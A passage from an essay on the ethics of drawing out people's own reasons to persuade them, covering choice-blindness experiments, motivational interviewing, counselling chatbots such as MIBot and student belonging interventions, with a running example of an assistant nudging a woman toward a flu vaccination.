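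Other researchers have repeated parts of the political work with mixed results. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, had found that Swedish voters detected at most 22% of altered survey answers, and that the procedure could change how they intended to vote. In Argentina, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, altered 4,848 answers in an online survey, and people let 55% of them stand. But only about 5% changed candidates after being told that an algorithm had placed them closer to the other one. Among people whose answers were unaltered, 3.9% changed, so the difference could easily be chance. People were also less confident in the altered answers they let stand than in their real ones, which suggests that some of them partly noticed the changes.

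The method also works outside politics. McKay, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *I once was blind*, used it on beliefs such as those about life after death, and people's religious attitudes then moved a long way toward the false answers. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI responses and explain their choice, the kind of judgement developers use to train AI systems. The participants caught only 9% of 200 swaps. It is less clear how long the changes last. The Lund team measured a shift after a week, but in an earlier experiment with faces, a change in preferences had disappeared by then.

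### Explanations that outlive their evidence

Accepting a reason too easily would matter less if people dropped it once the facts behind it were discredited. Davies (1997), in *Belief Persistence after Evidential Discrediting*, compared people who wrote their own explanation of an outcome with people who read one. After Davies discredited the outcome, the writers kept believing in it more than the readers did. The quality of the explanations didn't account for this, because the writers' beliefs still lasted longer in a second experiment, where judges preferred the supplied explanations to the ones people wrote.

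The two groups differed in this way only when Davies discredited the outcome. The problem appears only when someone has to change her mind, so a study that measures opinions straight after a persuasive message could miss it.

Suppose the assistant tells Dana that flu cases are rising in her town and asks why that might be. She mentions the cold weather, the new school term and the crowded buses. The next day, the assistant says the figures came from a different town. Dana still has a good explanation for a rise that may not have happened, and she is likely to go on half believing in it. Davies's results suggest that she would find it easier to stop believing in the rise if she had read the same explanation in a leaflet.

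In a third experiment, people also thought of fewer reasons against an outcome after explaining it themselves than after reading an explanation. One possible cause Davies considers is that recalling some ideas makes others harder to recall, as may have happened with Dana's bus ride.

### Which kind of argument gets checked

If respecting Dana's judgement means giving it a chance to reject bad reasons, these experiments suggest that supplying arguments respects it more than eliciting them does, at least while she is still undecided or unconvinced. People who prefer elicitation usually rank the two the other way, because elicitation treats the other person as a thinker rather than an audience. But a nurse who argues for vaccination invites Dana to look for a flaw, while the assistant gets a reason from her that she may never have looked at critically. This would be a problem even if people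 were perfectly good at source correction, since knowing where a reason came from doesn't reveal whether it is sound.

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier, one of Trouche's co-authors, and Dan Sperber think people reason like this because the main function of reasoning is "to devise and evaluate arguments intended to persuade" (quoted in *Toward a New Science of AI as Cognitive Infrastructure*, 2025). A speaker can open with a weak argument, because the other person will soon point out what is wrong with it and she can then improve it. Listeners have to be more careful, since they might end up believing something false. *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026) describes the result as a division of labour in which the group explores a question more thoroughly than one neutral person could, if each person argues hard for her own view and checks everyone else's.

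On this theory, the assistant takes the place of the other person in the conversation but doesn't question Dana's reasons as that person would. Dana offers a first attempt at a reason, as she might to a friend who would say, "Are you sure that was flu?" The assistant repeats it and asks for another. She could easily take this as a sign that her reason is sound.

The two-sided conversation has the same fault. Asking for reasons on both sides with equal care corrects the selection of reasons, but it doesn't improve their quality. The assistant also repeats Dana's objections without checking them. One is a rumour that the vaccine is a poor match for the virus in some years, and she never has to say where she heard it or whether it is true of this year.

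### Knowing, resisting and being questioned

People doing logic puzzles may be a poor guide to Dana. She has private knowledge about last winter and her father's visits, and she may have thought about both many times before the assistant asked. Nobody has such knowledge about the apples in an imaginary shop. Even in the puzzles, people who had answered correctly noticed the swap much more often than those who hadn't (64% against 41% in the first experiment), perhaps because people find it harder to mistake their own reason for a stranger's when they understand it well.

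This defence works better for what Dana cares about than for the facts she relies on. She is the authority on whether she worries about her father, but not on whether her vaccination would protect him. People also tend to overestimate how well they understand such things. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2013 study by Philip Fernbach and colleagues. People's views on policies became less extreme when they had to explain, step by step, how the policies would work, but not when they listed reasons for their position. Asking Dana "How would it help?" might therefore make her check her facts more than asking "What good might it do you?"

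Another objection is that the scrutiny people give to strangers' arguments may be mostly resistance. Trouche and colleagues' figures give this some support, since participants rejected about four in ten of their own arguments for right answers. In the first experiment, 44 of the 108 people who missed the swap (41%) had argued for the right answer. Of the 48 arguments that people accepted as a stranger's, 26 (54%) were for the right answer. In the second experiment, the share rose from 43% to 58%. Treating the arguments as a stranger's did improve the selection, but in the first experiment people rejected 18 arguments for the right answer along with 42 for wrong ones.

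A Scientific American article about the Lund experiments also favours lowering people's guard, suggesting that false feedback frees them from the urge to defend themselves against criticism and lets them consider the benefits of the other position. That may be true, but these participants considered the benefits of whichever position the tablet showed as theirs, and had no particular reason to consider its costs.

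If Mercier and Sperber are right, the obvious remedy is for a questioner to draw out Dana's reasons and then challenge them. This would combine the good fit of her own reasons with the scrutiny she would give a stranger's. Li and colleagues tested a mild version of this on 1,173 Americans who were about to discuss a policy in groups of three. Some spent seven minutes with a neutral chatbot that helped them separate what they knew from what they were assuming and imagine how an opponent might reason. Others answered written questions on the same points alone, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

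The chatbot groups had moderately better discussions than the groups given the written questions (d = 0.27) or the video (d = 0.31). A language model scored quality by how well people justified their claims and how they treated counterarguments, not by whether their reasons were true. The same questions on a page apparently did little for people working alone, roughly as Mercier and Sperber would predict. People who talked to the chatbot tended to change their opinions during that conversation, whereas the others changed theirs during the group discussion.

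The chatbot had no stake in what anyone concluded, but the developer of Dana's assistant does, and challenging her gives him another way to steer her. "How do you know it was flu?" might lose him a booking, while "Where did you hear that the vaccine was a poor match?" might gain him one. He could have the assistant ask only the second question, much as Lewin's expert dealt only with the housewives' objections.

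## Motivational interviewing: a therapy built on the client's own reasons

Motivational interviewing gives counsellors a method for deciding which of a client's reasons to pursue and which to let drop. They draw out the client's own motives for changing and avoid warnings and unrequested advice. The American psychologist William Miller first described the approach in 1983 as a treatment for problem drinkers, and later developed it with Stephen Rollnick. If the strongest version of the own-reasons test is right, nobody can manipulate a client this way.

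In *The evolution of motivational interviewing*, Miller recalls that trainees kept interrupting his demonstrations to find out why he had asked one question rather than another, and how he had chosen which of the client's remarks to repeat. Answering them made him aware that he had been following rules, and selecting among his clients' reasons, without realising it.

### How a session works

Miller and Rollnick divide a session into four processes, which *Motivational Interviewing for Workers with Disabling Musculoskeletal Disorders* summarises. The counsellor builds a working relationship with the client, agrees on a topic with them, gets them to voice arguments for change and helps them make a plan. In the third process the counsellor listens for change talk, the client's own statements in favour of changing. Sustain talk is the client's statements in favour of staying the same.

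Motivational interviewing uses open questions, reflections (saying back what the client said, often with a little added) and summaries. Carl Rogers's client-centred therapy relies on much the same skills, but motivational interviewing is "more goal-driven and directional", according to *Motivational Interviewing: moving from why to how with autonomy support*.

Suppose Dana sees a nurse who is trained in motivational interviewing and wants her to get a flu vaccine. The nurse makes a choice at each step below.

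1. The nurse asks, "What would be good about having it done?" She could have asked what had been putting Dana off. Dana says she might not lose another week of work, though last year's jab did leave her with a sore arm.
2. "Another week off would be hard on you," the nurse says. Dana mentioned two things and the nurse reflected one of them.
3. The nurse asks how important the vaccination is to her, from 0 to 10. Dana says 6. "Why a 6 and not a 3?" To answer, Dana has to explain why it matters to her at all, and she brings up her father's lungs. "Why a 6 and not a 9?" would have brought up the bus.
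4. The nurse asks to hear more about her father. She didn't ask to hear more about the sore arm.
5. Dana says that the clinic is forty minutes away and that she has heard the vaccine is sometimes a poor match. The nurse doesn't argue. "The journey is a nuisance, and you'd hate to give your father flu." She accepts one objection, passes over the other and ends on the reason in favour, which is the easiest part for Dana to pick up.
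6. The nurse sums up, with the lost week and the father at length and the bus in half a sentence. Then she asks what Dana would like to do.

The question about the number is the cleverest step because Dana's 6 is equally good evidence of enthusiasm and doubt, and the nurse chooses which one Dana will explain.

Counsellors do listen to sustain talk. The *Glossary of MI Terms* describes "coming alongside", in which the counsellor accepts and reflects a client's persistent objections instead of arguing against them. SAMHSA's *Enhancing Motivation for Change in Substance Use Disorder Treatment* (2019), a US government manual, treats resistance as a sign of mixed feelings rather than a trait of the client. This approach was a great improvement on clinics that told hesitant drinkers they were in denial or should come back when they were serious. However, the counsellor tries to strengthen only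 the client's reasons for change, not the objections.

### From the counsellor's question to the client's behaviour

Miller and his colleagues think the method works because counsellors affect how much change talk clients produce, and hearing themselves argue for change makes clients more likely to change.

Good evidence supports the first link. In *Chasing change talk* (Glynn and Moyers, 2010), nine trainee psychologists talked to 47 students who were worried about their drinking. Within each conversation, the trainees switched between evoking change talk and doing a functional analysis, which examines what leads up to someone's drinking and what follows from it. Change talk made up a larger share of what students said when the trainees were trying to evoke it (d = 1.19, a large effect). Each student talked to the same trainee in both styles, so differences between students can't explain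 the result.

Recordings of real treatment suggest that the direction of the question matters more than the counsellor's general manner. *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence* analysed 66 sessions with patients who had schizophrenia. When therapists asked about not taking medication, the patient's next statement favoured not taking it 58% of the time and taking it 8% of the time. That ratio is about seven to one, compared with four to one in the earlier illustration of biased scanning. After two-sided questions, 19% of next statements were against medication and 36% were in favour. Therapists may have asked about not taking medication when the patient was already leaning that way, so the questions probably don't explain the whole difference.

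In the same sessions, praising patients or reminding them that the choice was theirs led to a neutral reply nine times out of ten. *The Language of Change Among Individuals With Mild Intellectual Disability* reports a similar result for clients in addiction treatment. Change talk followed these supportive remarks 44 times, compared with the 43 expected by chance, but it did tend to follow questions and reflections aimed at change. So the remarks that most clearly respect a client's autonomy are not the ones that draw out the client's reasons.

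The second link is weaker. In 2003, Paul Amrhein and colleagues reported that what clients say in a session can help predict whether they later change. *Impact of Computer-Mediated Versus Face-to-Face Motivational-Type Interviews on Participants’ Language* describes their system, which sorts statements into desire, ability, reasons, need, readiness and commitment, and scores the strength of each from −5 to +5. Only commitment, such as "I swear I will never use marijuana," predicted abstinence. "I'm going to lose my kids" counts as a reason. If Amrhein is right, clients' promises predict what they will do better than their reasons do. A promise may work partly because people dislike going back on their word.

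Other researchers have found different patterns. *Mechanisms of Action of Brief Alcohol Interventions Remain Largely Unknown* describes a study by Baer and colleagues of 54 homeless adolescents who used alcohol or drugs and weren't seeking treatment. Their commitment statements didn't predict their later use. Those who gave reasons for change used less a month later, and those who said they couldn't or didn't want to change did worse at both follow-ups, although such statements were rare. When researchers pooled 13 studies of addiction counselling with 1,556 clients, people who voiced more reasons against changing, known as sustain talk, also tended to drink or use more afterwards.

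Even if change talk reliably predicts change, that wouldn't show that the talk causes it. Clients who are ready to quit drinking will naturally say more in favour of quitting. A counsellor could coax more change talk out of a reluctant client without making the client any readier to quit. The experiments on self-persuasion make it plausible that the talk has some effect, but the causal chain as a whole is unproven.

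*Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2023 review that found motivational interviewing better than no intervention for alcohol, tobacco and cannabis use. This benefit is awkward for the own-reasons test whether or not it comes from clients voicing their own reasons. If clients change because of what they hear themselves say, the counsellor's choice of questions is partly responsible for what they do. If they change because somebody was kind and listened for an hour, their stated reasons may have had little to do with it.

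### Asking for both sides

The laboratory experiments on self-persuasion had no group that gave reasons for and against with equal care. Counselling researchers have come closer to running that comparison, because in a rival technique called decisional balance, the counsellor explores both sides equally.

The idea goes back at least to 1772, when Benjamin Franklin advised Joseph Priestley to list pros and cons in two columns over several days. He wrote that hard choices are difficult because "all the reasons pro and con are not present to the mind" at once. Irving Janis, who had proposed biased scanning, later developed a formal version with Leon Mann. They intended it to help people decide well without influencing which option they chose.

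Decisional balance does badly as a way of getting people to change. In a 2006 trial with 509 students who drank heavily, Kate Carey and colleagues found that a motivational interview reduced drinking. When the interview included a decisional balance exercise, students did no better than the comparison group. The researchers suspected that the exercise had reminded students of what they liked about drinking. In an earlier trial with 131 students, decisional balance on its own had no effect after two weeks or six months, whether students did it in person or on paper.

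Gergana Nenkov and Peter Gollwitzer published four experiments in 2012 that help explain this. People still deciding whether to pursue a goal became less committed to it after considering the positive and negative consequences. Those who had already decided became more committed, apparently because they defended their decision. *Motivational Interviewing to Improve the Uptake of Colorectal Cancer Screening*, which concerns a decision closer to Dana's, similarly suggests that exploring people's mixed feelings may have made some of them less willing to be screened.

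These results are a reason for clinics to avoid decisional balance with undecided clients, but they also raise a doubt about whether one-sided elicitation respects a client's judgement. If an undecided person's commitment to change falls when she considers her reasons against it, then part of the commitment that one-sided questions produce may depend on her not considering them. The students in Carey's trial did get something out of drinking, and it's hard to see why reminding them of that would be disrespectful.

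A counsellor could fairly reply that drinkers don't need reminding of the pleasures of drink, which are vivid every Friday night, while the damage to their liver is easy to ignore. A balanced hour of counselling might therefore leave the client's thinking as lopsided as before. The same defence might apply to Dana if she had spent two months dwelling on the bus. It is more convincing for addiction, where counsellors know in general which side gets neglected, than for a choice such as whether to have children, on which people differ so much.

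### When counsellors shouldn't steer

In *Equipoise and Equanimity in Motivational Interviewing*, Miller (2012) uses "equipoise" for a counsellor's deliberate choice not to steer a client towards either option. He thinks a counsellor owes equipoise to a client who can't decide whether to have children. He would steer a man who injects heroin mixed with methamphetamine, and he leans towards steering, though less firmly, with a teenager who is considering whether to use condoms. When he chooses equipoise, he recommends decisional balance, in which the counsellor asks about, reflects and summarises both sides equally.

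This rule makes little sense if the boldest version of the own-reasons test is correct. A counsellor who asked an undecided couple only what they would love about having a baby would draw out only their own reasons, yet Miller thinks she would be interfering in something that is none of her business. He explains that people who argue for a position on something important to them tend to move towards it, as long as there is no "obvious coercion". Counsellors can cause this shift without meaning to. Miller cites a 1966 analysis in which Charles Truax found that even Rogers responded more favourably to some kinds of client statement than to others, although Rogers denied doing so.

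Deciding when to steer is harder. Miller likes a "waitress test", which he credits to Theresa Moyers. The counsellor imagines a waitress who works ten hours a day on her feet and whose taxes help pay the counsellor's salary, and asks whether she would be happy for the counsellor to have no opinion. She presumably wouldn't be if the client were a drunk driver. The test is a sensible check on counsellors being too detached, but it is based on what the public would want rather than what the client wants. The waitress might well want a publicly funded nurse to steer Dana towards a vaccination, but that wouldn't settle whether the nurse may do it by passing over half of what Dana says.

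### Is it manipulative?

The profession had argued about manipulation long before Miller's talk on equipoise. Miller (1994), in *Motivational Interviewing*, a paper on the ethics of the method, presents it as a middle way between passivity and coercion. The counsellor makes clients more aware that their behaviour conflicts with something they value more deeply. Miller points out that calling this "manipulative" combines a description with a condemnation, and he separates three things the description might mean:

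- The method is effective at changing behaviour.
- It changes the behaviour of people who weren't seeking change.
- It may work through processes that aren't immediately apparent.

Being effective is not a fault, since a good argument is effective too. The other two descriptions raise more serious concerns. People who weren't seeking change haven't authorised anyone to change them, and they can't easily resist or correct for a process that isn't apparent to them. Miller deserves credit for listing both.

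In *Motivational Interviewing*, Withers (1995) replied by asking whether the method raises any ethical problem that other psychological treatments don't, and suggested separating the goals of therapy from the means. Miller (1995) answered in *The ethics of motivational interviewing revisited* that a method is difficult to judge apart from its goals and context. That seems right, because a salesperson could use the same questions to sell Dana a gym contract, but Withers's distinction is still useful. A counsellor with an excellent goal can pursue it in a way that distorts the client's view of her own reasons, and equipoise doesn't protect against that because it depends on the goal.

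Defenders of the method usually have two better replies. One is that a counsellor can't create motives that aren't there. If Dana doesn't care about her father, the nurse won't get anywhere by asking about him. This rules out some abuses, but fewer than it seems to, because the method is meant for people with mixed feelings, who by definition have motives on both sides. The undecided couple would love some things about having a baby and dread others, so a counsellor could push them in either direction without creating any motive.

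A client's change talk does not always express what the client wants. *Toward systematic integration between self-determination theory and motivational interviewing* argues that guilt and outside pressure can also produce it. A smoker's "I need to stop" gets a high score whether he wants to quit or is only ashamed of himself.

The other reply is that the client came for help. A drinker who asks an alcohol clinic to help him cut down has chosen the goal himself, so one-sided questions serve his aim as well as the counsellor's. He can also guess what the staff hope he will say. Hardly any theory of manipulation would condemn questioning him this way.

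But many clients haven't asked for help. Miller's 1994 paper says that motivation typically becomes a problem when the therapist sees a need for change and the other person doesn't. *Moving from why to how with autonomy support* adds that the method seems particularly effective with people who resist change at first, and may be counterproductive with highly motivated ones. So the defence that the client sought help is weakest with the clients for whom the method is most useful. For example, in *Instant messaging-delivered brief motivational interviewing for noncommunicable disease patients*, Ho, Chan and colleagues (2026) recruited 728 smokers with chronic illnesses who had no intention of quitting, and assigned half of them to a brief motivational interview followed by six months of motivational messages on their phones. The smokers had agreed to join a trial, which is more than Dana did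 when she mentioned her vaccination to an assistant, but they weren't seeking help to quit.

Consent can close part of this gap. A counsellor can say, "I'd like to see you quit. Would you mind if I asked what you make of it?" A client who doesn't want to change can then refuse, or accept knowing what the questions are for, though she may still not notice which of her answers the counsellor doesn't follow up.

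### Asking a bereaved family

Black and Forsberg (2014), in *Would it be ethical to use motivational interviewing to increase family consent*, discuss using the method with relatives of someone who has died, to raise the number who agree to organ donation. Almost nothing supports the usual defence of the method in this case. The relatives didn't come for counselling and have no harmful habit to give up. They are grieving, and the main benefit goes to strangers. Black and Forsberg conclude that using the method would be permissible, but concede that nobody can guarantee that staff would never use it manipulatively.

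Their conclusion has some merit. A family in shock may refuse donation because refusing feels safest, and regret it later when they remember how generous the dead man was. A question like "What mattered to him?" could help them reach a decision they won't regret, while leaving them free to say that he hated hospitals and wanted to be left alone. "What good might come of this?" wouldn't give them the same chance to explain a refusal, and the person asking would know that patients were waiting for organs. At least the second of Miller's three descriptions applies in full, because the family never sought to have their minds changed.

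Shaw and Elger (2014), in *Persuading bereaved families to permit organ donation*, recommend something closer to supplying arguments. They say that many refusals rest on false beliefs, bias and misunderstanding, so doctors should take the time to point out families' mistakes. Suppose a daughter refuses because she believes that donation would rule out an open coffin. A counsellor who only drew out her reasons for donating might get her consent but leave her dreading the funeral. A doctor who told her the belief was false would be giving her a reason she hadn't stated, and most people would think he treated her better. He would also have to correct mistakes that favoured donation, or he too would be steering her.

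### AI counsellors for smokers

Motivational interviewing takes time and training, so automating it is attractive. In *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot*, Ali, Mahmood and colleagues (2025) at the University of Toronto tested a chatbot called MIBot. It runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o with a prompt that they refined with expert clinicians' help. They recruited 106 smokers online and paid them to talk with it by text. The median conversation lasted 19 minutes. Participants rated themselves from 0 to 10 before the conversation, immediately afterwards and a week later.

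| Average rating | Before | Just after | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of quitting | 5.7 | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| Confidence of succeeding | 2.8 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Readiness to quit now | 5.2 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

A week later, the increases in importance and confidence were statistically significant, but the increase in readiness wasn't. Confidence rose for about 60% of participants and fell for roughly one in seven. Most of the effect was therefore on whether smokers thought they could quit rather than on how much quitting mattered to them. This reduces the ethical worry, since few smokers would object to feeling more capable.

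The study had no control group, and the way Ali and colleagues chose participants makes this a serious weakness. From 159 smokers, they kept mainly those with low confidence. People who score unusually low on one day tend to score somewhat higher on another even if nothing has happened in between, so part of the 1.7-point increase may have happened anyway. Participants were also paid, and may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

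MIBot imitated motivational interviewing very well. An automated coding system classified 98% of its remarks as consistent with the method, compared with 92% in a collection of high-quality human demonstrations. Change talk made up 59% of the smokers' statements for or against change, compared with 53% in the demonstrations. Smokers rated MIBot's empathy 42 out of 50, a little below the 46 that nurses typically get.

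The design also shows how selection can be built into software. A second copy of GPT-4o checked each reply before the smoker saw it. It flagged replies that encouraged self-harm and replies that "explicitly" reinforced the client's current behaviour, which the prompt labelled "Evokes Sustain Talk". MIBot had to replace any flagged reply. The prompt made an exception for exploratory questions and neutral reflections, so MIBot could still ask what a smoker got out of smoking, and sometimes did. A counselling chatbot shouldn't tell people to carry on smoking, but a developer could put the same kind of filter on Dana's assistant and have it reject any reply that took the bus ride seriously.

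One published conversation shows how a reflection can add to what a client has said. When asked what made them curious about quitting, the client mentioned how much money they would save. MIBot asked what they would spend it on, and they said "home decor". When it asked whether they had been dreaming of any particular changes, they said not really. But in its closing summary, MIBot told the client that home decor "brings excitement about transforming your living space". The client had expressed no excitement beyond typing "great", and the summary left out their earlier worry about what to do with their hands, but they didn't object. Like the tablet that altered people's political answers, MIBot attributed to someone an attitude they hadn't expressed, though this case is much milder and MIBot had no intention to deceive.

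Participants knew they were talking to a chatbot about smoking. Ali and colleagues published excerpts from the consent form, in which the researchers warn that thinking about smoking could be stressful and might temporarily increase the urge to smoke. They also say they will use the data to develop chatbots that "can have conversations with individuals about their smoking habits". In these excerpts, they don't mention that this chatbot was meant to move people towards quitting, or that a program was screening its replies. Most participants could have guessed the aim, since they had just rated how important quitting was to them. They were less likely to guess how that aim would affect which of their remarks the chatbot followed up on.

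Better trials are only beginning. *New Doc on the Block*, a 2025 review of AI systems that deliver motivational interviewing, found 15 studies, of which three were randomised. Two of those compared a motivational chatbot with a confrontational one, which is a weak comparison. A 2025 pilot, *ChatGPT-Based Chatbot for Help Quitting Smoking via Text Messaging*, had 23 participants and mainly tested whether people would use the chatbot (16 did). An earlier trial had a more impressive result, but it provides little evidence about the effect of eliciting reasons. *Data Augmentation Supporting a Conversational Agent Designed for Smoking Cessation Support Groups* (2025) reports that 63% of people who completed that trial's 42-day programme with a chatbot called QuitBot had not smoked for 30 days, compared with 38.5% of a group that used a text-message service. People who finish a six-week programme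 are probably the ones who were doing well, and QuitBot offered a whole course of support.

*Technology Assisted Motivational Interviewing* registers a larger randomised trial, with 440 smokers over six months. Those who keep smoking get up to two texts a week inviting them back to the chatbot. Another trial, the University of Hong Kong's *Promoting Smoking Cessation in the Community Via "Quit to Win" Contest 2026*, will verify whether participants have stopped smoking, but had not begun recruiting by mid-2026. Trials like these can show whether chatbots help people quit. To measure how much the steering contributes, a trial would also need a chatbot that was just as warm but asked about reasons for and against quitting.

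Developers can now improve their questions without real smokers. *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (2026) evaluates counsellors using clients simulated by language models. In a master's thesis on MIBot, Mahmood simulated real participants and found that the motivation in the simulated clients' language correlated fairly well with that of their real counterparts (0.57). The simulated clients produced 54% less motivational language with a confrontational chatbot than with one that followed the method. This is a sensible way to identify a bad counsellor before patients use it. It would also let a developer test thousands of opening questions overnight and keep whichever produced the most change talk.

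## Students' essays about belonging, and when a reason counts as one's own

Smokers who talked to MIBot could guess that its designers wanted them to quit. Students in an experiment by the psychologists Walton and Cohen (2011) had much less chance of guessing the researchers' aim. They thought they were giving advice to future students, but the researchers were trying to change how the participants themselves saw college.

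Walton and Cohen were interested in how students explain a bad day. After a harsh comment from a professor, anyone new to a college might wonder whether she belongs there. A Black student may also suspect that people like her don't belong. If she believes it, she may avoid classmates and professors and end up with fewer friends. The exercise offered a different explanation, that most students worry about belonging at first and the worry fades.

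The 92 participants, 49 Black and 43 white, were in their second semester at a selective American college. In a session of about an hour, they read what they took to be survey results showing that most older students had doubted that they belonged but later felt at home. They then wrote essays about how their own experience echoed the survey, turned the essays into speeches and delivered them to a video camera. Walton and Cohen wanted participants to "self-generate the intervention message", and told them that future students would see the material. A control group did the same with a survey on an unrelated subject, such as changes in students' political attitudes.

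Over the next three years, Black students who had done the belonging exercise earned grades about a quarter of a point higher, on a four-point scale, than Black students in the control group. The grade gap between Black and white students was 0.29 points in the control group and 0.14 among those who did the exercise. The exercise did not significantly affect white students' grades. Surveys from the week after the session suggest why the exercise might have helped. In the control group, Black students felt they belonged less when more had gone wrong (an average correlation of −0.45). Among Black students who had done the exercise, the correlation was almost zero.

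At the end of college, 79% of the participants remembered taking part, but only 8% recalled the main content of the survey and only 14% thought the study had affected their time at college. Black students who had done the belonging exercise credited it with no more influence than the control group credited to theirs. But when Walton and Cohen asked both groups to describe their own experiences, half of the students who had done the belonging exercise volunteered that their social lives had improved over time, compared with a fifth of the control group. With 38 people answering, that difference falls just short of statistical significance, but if it is real, the students had kept the idea that social life improves and forgotten that it came from the exercise.

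People can't correct for the influence of a source they have forgotten. Most adults couldn't say who taught them that a bad week passes, but that is little reason to doubt the belief. Forgetting is more worrying when remembering the source would have changed what the person thought of the belief.

### Larger trials

The result for grades rests on only 37 Black students, and later studies mostly found smaller effects. In *Social Belonging Interventions* (2022), the US Education Department's What Works Clearinghouse reviewed six adequate studies of academic achievement, with 3,640 students in total. Walton and Cohen's study and one other found statistically significant benefits. The average effect across the six was about a quarter the size of Walton and Cohen's.

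Walton and 36 collaborators then ran a much larger trial, with 26,911 students at 22 American colleges. Stanford's *Improving student success through social belonging* (2023) describes an online version of the exercise, which students completed in under half an hour before starting college. Among groups that had tended to drop out more, the share completing the first year full-time rose by two percentage points, but only at colleges that gave those groups real opportunities to belong. The researchers estimate that about 12,000 more students would finish their first year if every comparable college used the exercise. That is a large effect for so little effort, though much smaller than halving a gap in grades.

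The newest evidence is worse for the method. *The (Lack of) Efficacy of Social Belonging and Growth Mindset Interventions* (Alam, Oreopoulos and Petronijevic, 2026) reports four experiments with nearly 12,000 students at two Canadian universities, testing one exercise about belonging and another that taught that ability grows with effort. Neither had any effect on grades or on whether students stayed at university, and the researchers found no subgroup that clearly benefited. A blog post about the paper, *Efficacy of Social Belonging and Growth Mindset interventions among college students* (2026), quotes the possible explanation that few of these students had the worries the exercises address.

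So the belonging exercise probably helps some students in some colleges. If a hidden aim needs a justification, and the justification is that students benefit, that justification is much weaker at a university where they don't.

### Stealthy methods

Yeager and Walton (2011), in *Social-Psychological Interventions in Education*, call this and similar exercises "stealthy". None of the students heard a direct appeal or learned that someone was trying to improve their performance. In one study they review, Joshua Aronson and colleagues asked college students to write to younger "pen pals" that intelligence can grow, and the writers' own grades rose.

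Yeager and Walton think stealth helps partly because students who don't feel controlled don't resist. As with Dana, that could mean students weren't being controlled or that they didn't notice they were. Yeager and Walton also count it as an advantage that stealth lets students take the credit when they do better. Students deserve most of the credit, since they did the work, but if the exercise helped, a student who credits only herself has an incomplete explanation of her success.

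Yeager and Walton's best argument is that disclosing an exercise's purpose can stigmatize students. If a college told its Black freshmen that it was worried about their sense of belonging and had prepared an exercise to help, it would give them a new reason to worry. That harm wouldn't come from exposing a trick, so an exercise that stops working once students know its purpose isn't necessarily manipulative. Yeager and Walton cite an experiment on a different exercise, writing about one's most important values, which worked less well when people knew it was supposed to make them feel better.

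Dana's developer can't use this argument, because Dana wouldn't feel insulted to learn that he wants more people vaccinated. Colleges may not need it. They could tell every new student, "We give this to everyone because it seems to help people settle in." That would reveal the aim without singling anybody out, and a trial could show whether the exercise still worked.

Stigma may also explain why asking students for their own reasons sometimes helps where giving them reasons backfires. Yeager and Walton describe an experiment in which school students wrote about how their science lessons applied to their own lives. Among students who had expected to do badly, those who wrote these essays ended the semester with grades 0.8 of a point higher than those who only summarised the lessons. In another study, researchers told students why the work mattered, and those with low expectations lost interest.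 Yeager and Walton suspect that hearing that the work was important reminded these students that they might fail at it. If so, asking them for reasons was kinder than supplying them, whether or not it was also more respectful.

### Their words, other people's evidence

The belonging exercise combines elicitation with supplied argument. The survey gave students the conclusion and examples of how to support it, and they then found support in their own lives. One of the researchers, quoted in TIME's *Belonging Matters*, said the team wanted students to reframe their own experience "through the lens of this narrative". The elicitation was one-sided because the task was to describe how their experience resembled the survey, although a student who had been miserable since September and expected to stay that way could have written that instead.

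Students in the 2011 study had been at college for a semester, so they could compare the message with their own experience. Students in the 2023 trial hadn't started college yet. They spent an average of seven and a half minutes writing their own stories to tell future students that worries about belonging are normal and fade, but their evidence about college came almost entirely from the older students' accounts. Under the strongest version of the own-reasons test, both groups' reasons are equally their own.

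The message is also truer for some students than for others. Kroeper, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets to Belong in College?*, analysed answers from 15,143 students in the control group of the large trial. No college gave all its groups of students adequate opportunities to belong, and Black, Asian and first-generation students were less likely than others to have them. Kroeper and colleagues imagine a student called Jordan, who has few real friends on campus and finds professors unresponsive when she reaches out. If Jordan writes an essay about how such troubles pass, she may mistake her college's failings for the ordinary difficulty of settling in.

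In practice, she may not believe it for long. Walton compares the message to a seed that withers in poor soil, and the trial found no benefit for groups without real opportunities to belong. For students who have those opportunities, believing they belong can help make it true. A student who expects to fit in approaches more people, and by her final year she may have good friends. Her belief then rests on those friends rather than on an essay she barely remembers. Dana can't get that kind of evidence from her booking, because keeping the appointment won't show that the benefits outweighed the bus ride.

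### Endorsing a motive now

Some philosophers fear that hidden influence leaves people acting for reasons that aren't authentically theirs. Whether Dana's worry about her father could be such a reason depends on one's theory of autonomy, which is roughly the ability to govern oneself. The main theories disagree about what makes a motive part of the self that governs.

Harry Frankfurt's theory, from a 1971 paper, is about a person's current attitude to her motives. An addict may want a drug and also want not to be moved by that desire. If he takes the drug anyway, the desire moves him against his will. In Frankfurt's view, someone acts of her own free will when the desire that moves her is the one she wants to be moved by. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* point out that Frankfurt was writing about free will, but other philosophers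 adopted the idea as a model of autonomy.

Dana easily passes Frankfurt's test, because she worries about her father and is surely glad to be someone who does. The student who goes back to a professor after a harsh comment also passes, provided she wants to be moved by her confidence. But Dana would also pass after the two-sided conversation, whichever way she decided, as long as she endorsed the motive behind her decision. So Frankfurt's theory can't explain why anyone would prefer one conversation to the other.

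### Rousseau's tutor

Jean-Jacques Rousseau described a much more thorough form of indirect influence in *Emile* (1762), a treatise on education in which a tutor raises an imaginary boy from infancy. The tutor rarely gives orders, but arranges Emile's surroundings so that the boy wants what the tutor has planned for him and believes he is his own master. Rousseau recommends this openly, because there is "no subjection so complete as that which preserves the forms of freedom".

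One episode comes close to elicitation. Emile interrupts a lesson about the sun's position to ask what use it is, and the tutor lets the subject drop. The next morning he takes the boy for a walk near Montmorency and pretends to be lost. When Emile is hungry and in tears, the tutor asks him where the forest was when they looked at it from the town, and how one can find north at midday. Emile works out from the shadows that the town must lie to the south, finds his way to lunch and declares that astronomy is useful after all.

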